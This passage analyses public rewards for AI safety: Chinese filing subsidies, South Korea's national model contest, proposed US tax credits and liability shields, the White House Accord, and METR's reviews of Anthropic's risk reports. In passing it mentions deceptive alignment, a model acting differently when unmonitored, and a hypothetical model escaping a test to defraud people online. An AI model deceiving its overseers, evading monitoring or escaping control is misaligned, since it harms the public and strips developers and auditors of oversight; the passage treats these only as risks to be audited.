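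The way cities use their registration counts suggests that they mainly want local AI companies. In January 2026, Beijing announced that it had more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*, 2026). Zhuhai's Xiangzhou district keeps a similar tally and helps start-ups through the process (China Services Info, *Zhuhai's Xiangzhou district home to two new AI firms*, 2025). That help may improve safety more than cash does if it teaches inexperienced developers how to test a model.

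The design of the payments also suggests that they reward legal compliance rather than safety. A model that passes 90 percent of the content test earns the same as one that passes 99 percent, so the payments give developers no financial reason to exceed the minimum. The Longgang and Chongqing rules do not require a company to repay the money if its model later proves unsafe, although more detailed local rules could. The national standard calls for a new internal assessment after each major update, but Chongqing pays only for the first filing.

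Another Longgang subsidy might have a more lasting effect. It refunds 30 percent of what software companies spend on services from models that have been filed or have passed a third-party evaluation, up to 2 million yuan a year. Because the subsidy grows with sales, it gives developers that serve only businesses, and might not otherwise need to file, a continuing reason to have their models assessed. Its value for safety depends on what the third-party evaluation covers, which the rules don't specify.

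### South Korea's competition

South Korea's science ministry funds a few teams to build national AI models and drops the weakest after each round. It helps pay for chips, data and engineering, and wants the models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*.

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two of the five teams, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)). The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud's model failed the originality requirement, while NC AI was eliminated for its low overall score. A new team, Motif, joined for the second round. On 18 August the ministry narrowly eliminated Motif and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI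 Research.

Safety counted for little in the second round. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, experts' judgements 35 and users' ratings 25, The Asia Business Daily reported. Up to 25 of the benchmark points came from an international performance index, on which Motif scored highest with 11.9, according to Money Today (2026). That leaves 15 points for a Korean benchmark covering seven areas, including safety. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100. In the EU's gigafactory tender, the whole heading that includes trustworthiness is worth at most 3 points.

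Two points could matter in a close contest, but nobody appears to have attributed Motif's elimination to safety. Published accounts of the two rounds do not seem to describe any role for South Korea's AI Safety Institute in the scoring, and there is no sign that its tests affected a team's funding.

The Korean competition has the stronger threat, because a team that scores badly loses its support, while a Chinese company that has filed its model keeps the payment. But the Korean teams are competing mainly on performance. Based on the race models, this will probably pull computing away from safety if more capable models are much harder to make safe. That pressure may grow, since Money Today reports that the ministry is considering a major restructuring of the project because the teams' models lag far behind the global frontier. The ministry could reduce the pressure by comparing the scores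 only of teams that pass the institute's tests.

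## Proposals to reward certified safety

The Chinese payments reward an assessment that mostly concerns what a chatbot may say. Several American proposals would reward developers for reducing more serious risks. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits, preference in government purchasing, and prizes. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks rewards stand a better chance than mandates while Washington is hostile to regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests protecting developers from some lawsuits if they opt into private certification. Ball later became the main author of the White House's AI Action Plan.

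| Proposal | Who pays | What earns the reward | Who certifies | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers | Spending on safety research | Auditors | The tax office refuses or reclaims the credit |
| Tax credit for customers | Taxpayers | Buying a certified AI service | A certifying body | Customers lose the credit |
| AI Safety Charter | Federal agencies, mostly through their purchasing | Showing leadership in safety | Not settled | The developer loses its priority |
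| Private certification | People harmed by misuse, who lose the right to sue | Meeting a certifier's standards | Private bodies licensed by government | The developer loses its protection |

The first three proposals are Arbel's. Arbel leaves their sanctions open, so the last column gives what would normally follow.

### A tax credit for safety research

Arbel models the proposal on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, and Arbel argues that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. AI developers have a similar problem with how they allocate resources. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team 1 to 2 percent.

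The comparison overstates the effect of tax credits, because the Act also protected each approved drug from direct competitors for seven years. Rare diseases are also easier to define than safety research. Officials can count patients, but much safety research is hard to separate from commercial work because it also makes AI models more useful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of alignment research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots.

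If Congress offered a 25 percent tax credit for safety research, a developer that claimed it on $400 million of research would owe $100 million less in taxes. If the developer would have spent 30 percent of the $400 million without the credit, then $280 million is new spending, and each new dollar costs taxpayers 36 cents. If it would have spent 80 percent anyway, only $80 million is new, and each new dollar costs taxpayers $1.25. At 75 percent, each new dollar costs taxpayers one dollar. Above that, the government could get more research by paying for it directly.

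The developer could also relabel ordinary product research as safety work. In the last two rows below, it does the same $400 million of safety research but claims the credit on $600 million.

| Case | Credit | New safety spending | Public cost per new dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent would have happened anyway | $100 million | $280 million | $0.36 |
| 80 percent would have happened anyway | $100 million | $80 million | $1.25 |
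| 30 percent, with $200 million relabelled | $150 million | $280 million | $0.54 |
| 80 percent, with $200 million relabelled | $150 million | $80 million | $1.88 |

In the 80 percent case, which is more realistic, a 25 percent discount raises the developer's safety spending by a quarter, from $320 million to $400 million. In the 30 percent case, the same discount more than triples that spending. In a 2000 review of research tax credits, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen found that a dollar of credit typically leads to a dollar of new research.

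Arbel takes the relabelling problem seriously and leaves the audit rules to a companion paper with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal. Arbel also argues that companies would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capability research, because they already have strong reasons to fund that research. This argument does not address an easier scheme, in which a company diverts nothing and describes work it was already doing as safety research.

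The $200 million of relabelled work is worth $50 million in extra credit. If the tax office caught the company and charged the usual 20 percent penalty for a careless claim, the company would repay the $50 million and pay a further $10 million. Relabelling would therefore be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above 83 percent. The 75 percent penalty for fraud would lower that figure to 57 percent, but the tax office would have to prove intent, which is hard when experts disagree about what counts as safety work.

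Congress could pay only for growth in safety spending. In the 80 percent case, a credit on the $80 million above the old level would cost $20 million, or 25 cents per new dollar. But this version is even more exposed to relabelling. The same $200 million of relabelled spending would raise the claim from $80 million to $280 million and the credit from $20 million to $70 million, while an ordinary credit would rise only by half. Officials would also have to establish what each company used to spend.

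A tax credit would do little for a developer without taxable profit unless the developer could sell it or claim it in cash, as companies could with clean-energy credits. In the race models of Jensen and colleagues, a discount on safety research also works less well than a subsidy that depends on an audited level of safety.

### Rewards for buyers and suppliers

Arbel's second tax credit would go to customers. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified AI service might get $100,000 off its taxes, at Arbel's example rate of 10 percent. This credit could influence foreign developers, who would need a certificate to compete on price in the American market. Arbel compares it to tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in Asia to redesign their products.

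A 10 percent credit for customers who buy certified AI services could decide a sale between two similar services. But once every leading developer had a certificate, the credit would favour none of them and would become a general subsidy for using AI. If customers spent $50 billion a year on certified services, the credit would cost $5 billion. It would also enlarge the market that developers are racing to win, and developers could raise their prices to capture part of the credit.

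The comparison with appliances has another weakness. Arbel wants AI certificates to cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different goals, but nobody has a measurement for that comparable to a laboratory's measurement of a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them every six or twelve months.

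The AI Safety Charter would cost the government less. Developers that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department as proof that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. The dispute also shows why a charter would need criteria set by statute, to stop agencies from rewarding the supplier most willing to accept their demands.

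Arbel also suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. The evidence for such awards is mixed. Workplaces in a federal scheme that recognises good safety practice have injury rates about half their industry's average, but the scheme admits only workplaces that already have good records. Developers often train towards the tests that bring them attention, so Arbel's claim that a lab can't reliably fake its way up a public safety leaderboard is too optimistic.

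### Protection from lawsuits

Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license several private certifiers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a certifier's published safety and security standards and pass an audit every year. Ball would regulate the company rather than individual models, so that a certifier could examine internal models and research practices as well as finished products.

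In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer for injury or damage to property. They could still sue over the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people online. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw the protection if the developer broke the certifier's standards.

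The reward could be large. Suppose a developer faced a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $10 billion because a customer used its model in an attack. Protection from that liability would be worth about $100 million a year, not counting legal fees, so the developer would gain from any certification that cost less. Ball also considers a narrower version that covers only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. That would remove the reward in this example but preserve the threat of a lawsuit over the worst disasters. The narrower version would be better for a government that did not yet trust the certifiers.

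Ball argues that courts do not hold telephone companies responsible for fraud committed by phone, and that AI will be a similar basic technology. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company does not normally listen to calls, while a developer that runs its own model can monitor requests and refuse some of them. Ball lists such monitoring among a developer's possible safeguards.

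Victims would bear much of the cost. Ball notes that victims receive only about half the money awarded in American injury lawsuits, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. Certified developers could pay into a similar fund for victims of AI misuse, though Ball's outline does not include one.

Competition between certifiers could lower standards, since developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every company it had certified would lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but officials might hesitate to punish so many companies at once. A developer that learned of a violation by another of the certifier's clients would also have a reason to keep quiet.

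The protection is not a subsidy as defined here, because the government contributes no money. However, a funder could require Ball's certificate before considering an application.

### Bills and official programmes

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, was similar to Ball's idea. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. It did not pass that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would have protected developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors used their products. Developers would have had to publish technical documentation and keep it up to date, but no outside body would have certified their models.

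California's frontier AI law of September 2025 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, whose goals include supporting safe AI. The law does not require the cluster's users to pass a safety evaluation.

Britain funds safety research more directly. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that offers researchers grants and computing time for alignment work. Public money goes to specific research proposals, so nobody has to work out which part of a company's budget counts as safety. The fund is small, but this design avoids most of the problems of the tax credit.

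No bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to make federal grants, computing time or tax relief depend on independent certification of AI safety.

### What a certifier could check

A certifier could look at what a company puts into safety, what procedures it follows, or how much risk remains.

Spending, staff and computing time are the easiest safety inputs to verify. An auditor can compare payroll records, invoices and computer logs with what the company claims. Access to OpenAI's logs could have let an auditor notice that the safety team was not getting its promised 20 percent of computing power. But a company can relabel spending, and a large budget can pay for poor research.

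Procedures are harder to check but give a funder more information. A certifier could establish whether a company tested a model for dangerous abilities before staff started using it, who could copy the model's weights, and how quickly the company reported an incident. The certifier could also repeat some of the tests or hire people to try to steal a file. It would need access to the company's systems and staff, and the company might still run a test badly or choose an easy one.

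Funders care about the level of risk, but nobody can measure it directly. A certifier has to weigh indirect evidence about events that have never happened, including what a model might do if it were more capable or detected that it was unmonitored.

### What METR learned about Anthropic

The best evidence of these limits comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models.

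Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company is very unlikely, where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also states that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A certifier would have to decide what probabilities these terms represent. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the remaining risk is at most 2 percent. If the first figure should be 15 percent, the remaining risk is up to 6 percent. No existing test could determine whether 5 or 15 percent is right.

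In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

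A certificate based on that reasoning would expire with the next, more capable model, so a funder would need a new assessment for each major model, not just a yearly audit.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, but a funder could not rely on every company to do the same.

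Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis but could still redact confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Better access did not settle the question, as much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

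If a subsidy had depended on AI speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two, the same evidence could have supported paying it or stopping it. Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was below that level. The private version of the statement put the best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

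Outside review is still worth having. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR expected the company to revise the public version. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information, including their internal models' raw reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company. A funder could require a copy of such a report so that officials could see the evidence without exposing it to competitors.

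### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
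2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before standards are due for the controls the auditor will assess.

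The Accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) similarly describes the companies as free to press ahead. Gan expects the audits to lower risk only by raising safety effort, since the Accord does not limit speed. A company that missed the 31 December deadline would probably risk only bad publicity.

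These audits could support a funding condition because they concern procedures, which outsiders can check. The signatories have already promised to pay for them, so a condition that repeated the promise would add little to their costs, and even a modest subsidy or quick access to electricity might persuade them to accept it. The public would gain a way to enforce the promise but little additional safety work. The condition would have more effect on developers that have not signed, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

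The Accord would first need some additions. The funder would have to receive the auditor's full report, including anything the company removed from the public version. The auditor would also need a published standard, which the government has not consistently provided. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in August 2026 but did not release it. Without a public standard, a company could not know in advance what would make it lose the money, and a court might find the condition too vague to enforce.

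The contract would also have to specify what happens after a bad report. Ending the subsidy at the first fault would encourage companies to hide problems from their auditors. It would be better to set a deadline for fixing each serious problem and withhold the next payment until the auditor confirms the repair. The Accord already calls for companies to fix what their auditors find, so the contract would add a deadline and a financial incentive.

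### Objections and replies

Critics of outside auditing worry that companies will capture their auditors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

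METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against capture, but no public money depended on it. An auditor whose report could cost a client $100 million would come under much more pressure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments whose sellers paid for the ratings. A funder can reduce this danger by choosing and paying the auditor and by writing the auditor's right of access into the funding contract. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. But there are so few experts that very strict rules could exclude everyone qualified to do the work.

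Another objection is that companies will do the paperwork and little else. This is a reasonable fear, since some laboratory biosafety committees rarely met. Surprise checks, tests that change from year to year, and interviews with staff the auditor picks would help. Even simple requirements have some value, because it is easy to prove that a company skipped a required test.

Certification could also entrench large companies. A $10 million audit would take 10 percent of the budget of a developer that spent $100 million a year, but only 0.1 percent for one that spent $10 billion. A funder could apply the full requirements only to developers above a threshold of training compute, and pay for the audits of smaller companies that cross it. In some race models, having fewer competitors improves safety, but that is a poor reason to exclude small companies on purpose, since a few dominant developers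 could charge more and would have greater influence over their regulators.

The most basic objection is that governments should not pay companies to avoid endangering the public, just as nobody pays restaurants to keep rat poison out of the kitchen. Arbel replies that mandates have little political support, that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones, and that rewards can establish the practices that courts and regulators later expect. Arbel also says that rewards don't rule out other policies. This is too optimistic, since companies that receive a safety credit would have a reason to lobby against a law that required the same work without the credit. Ball's protection would also directly block some lawsuits that might otherwise set a standard of care.

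Securing a model against theft and testing it for dangerous abilities are precautions against harm the company itself might cause, and the law could simply require them. Public money is easier to justify for published alignment research, because it also helps competitors, which gives each company reason to do too little of it. A government could pay for the results when they are published instead of giving a credit for whatever the company calls safety spending.
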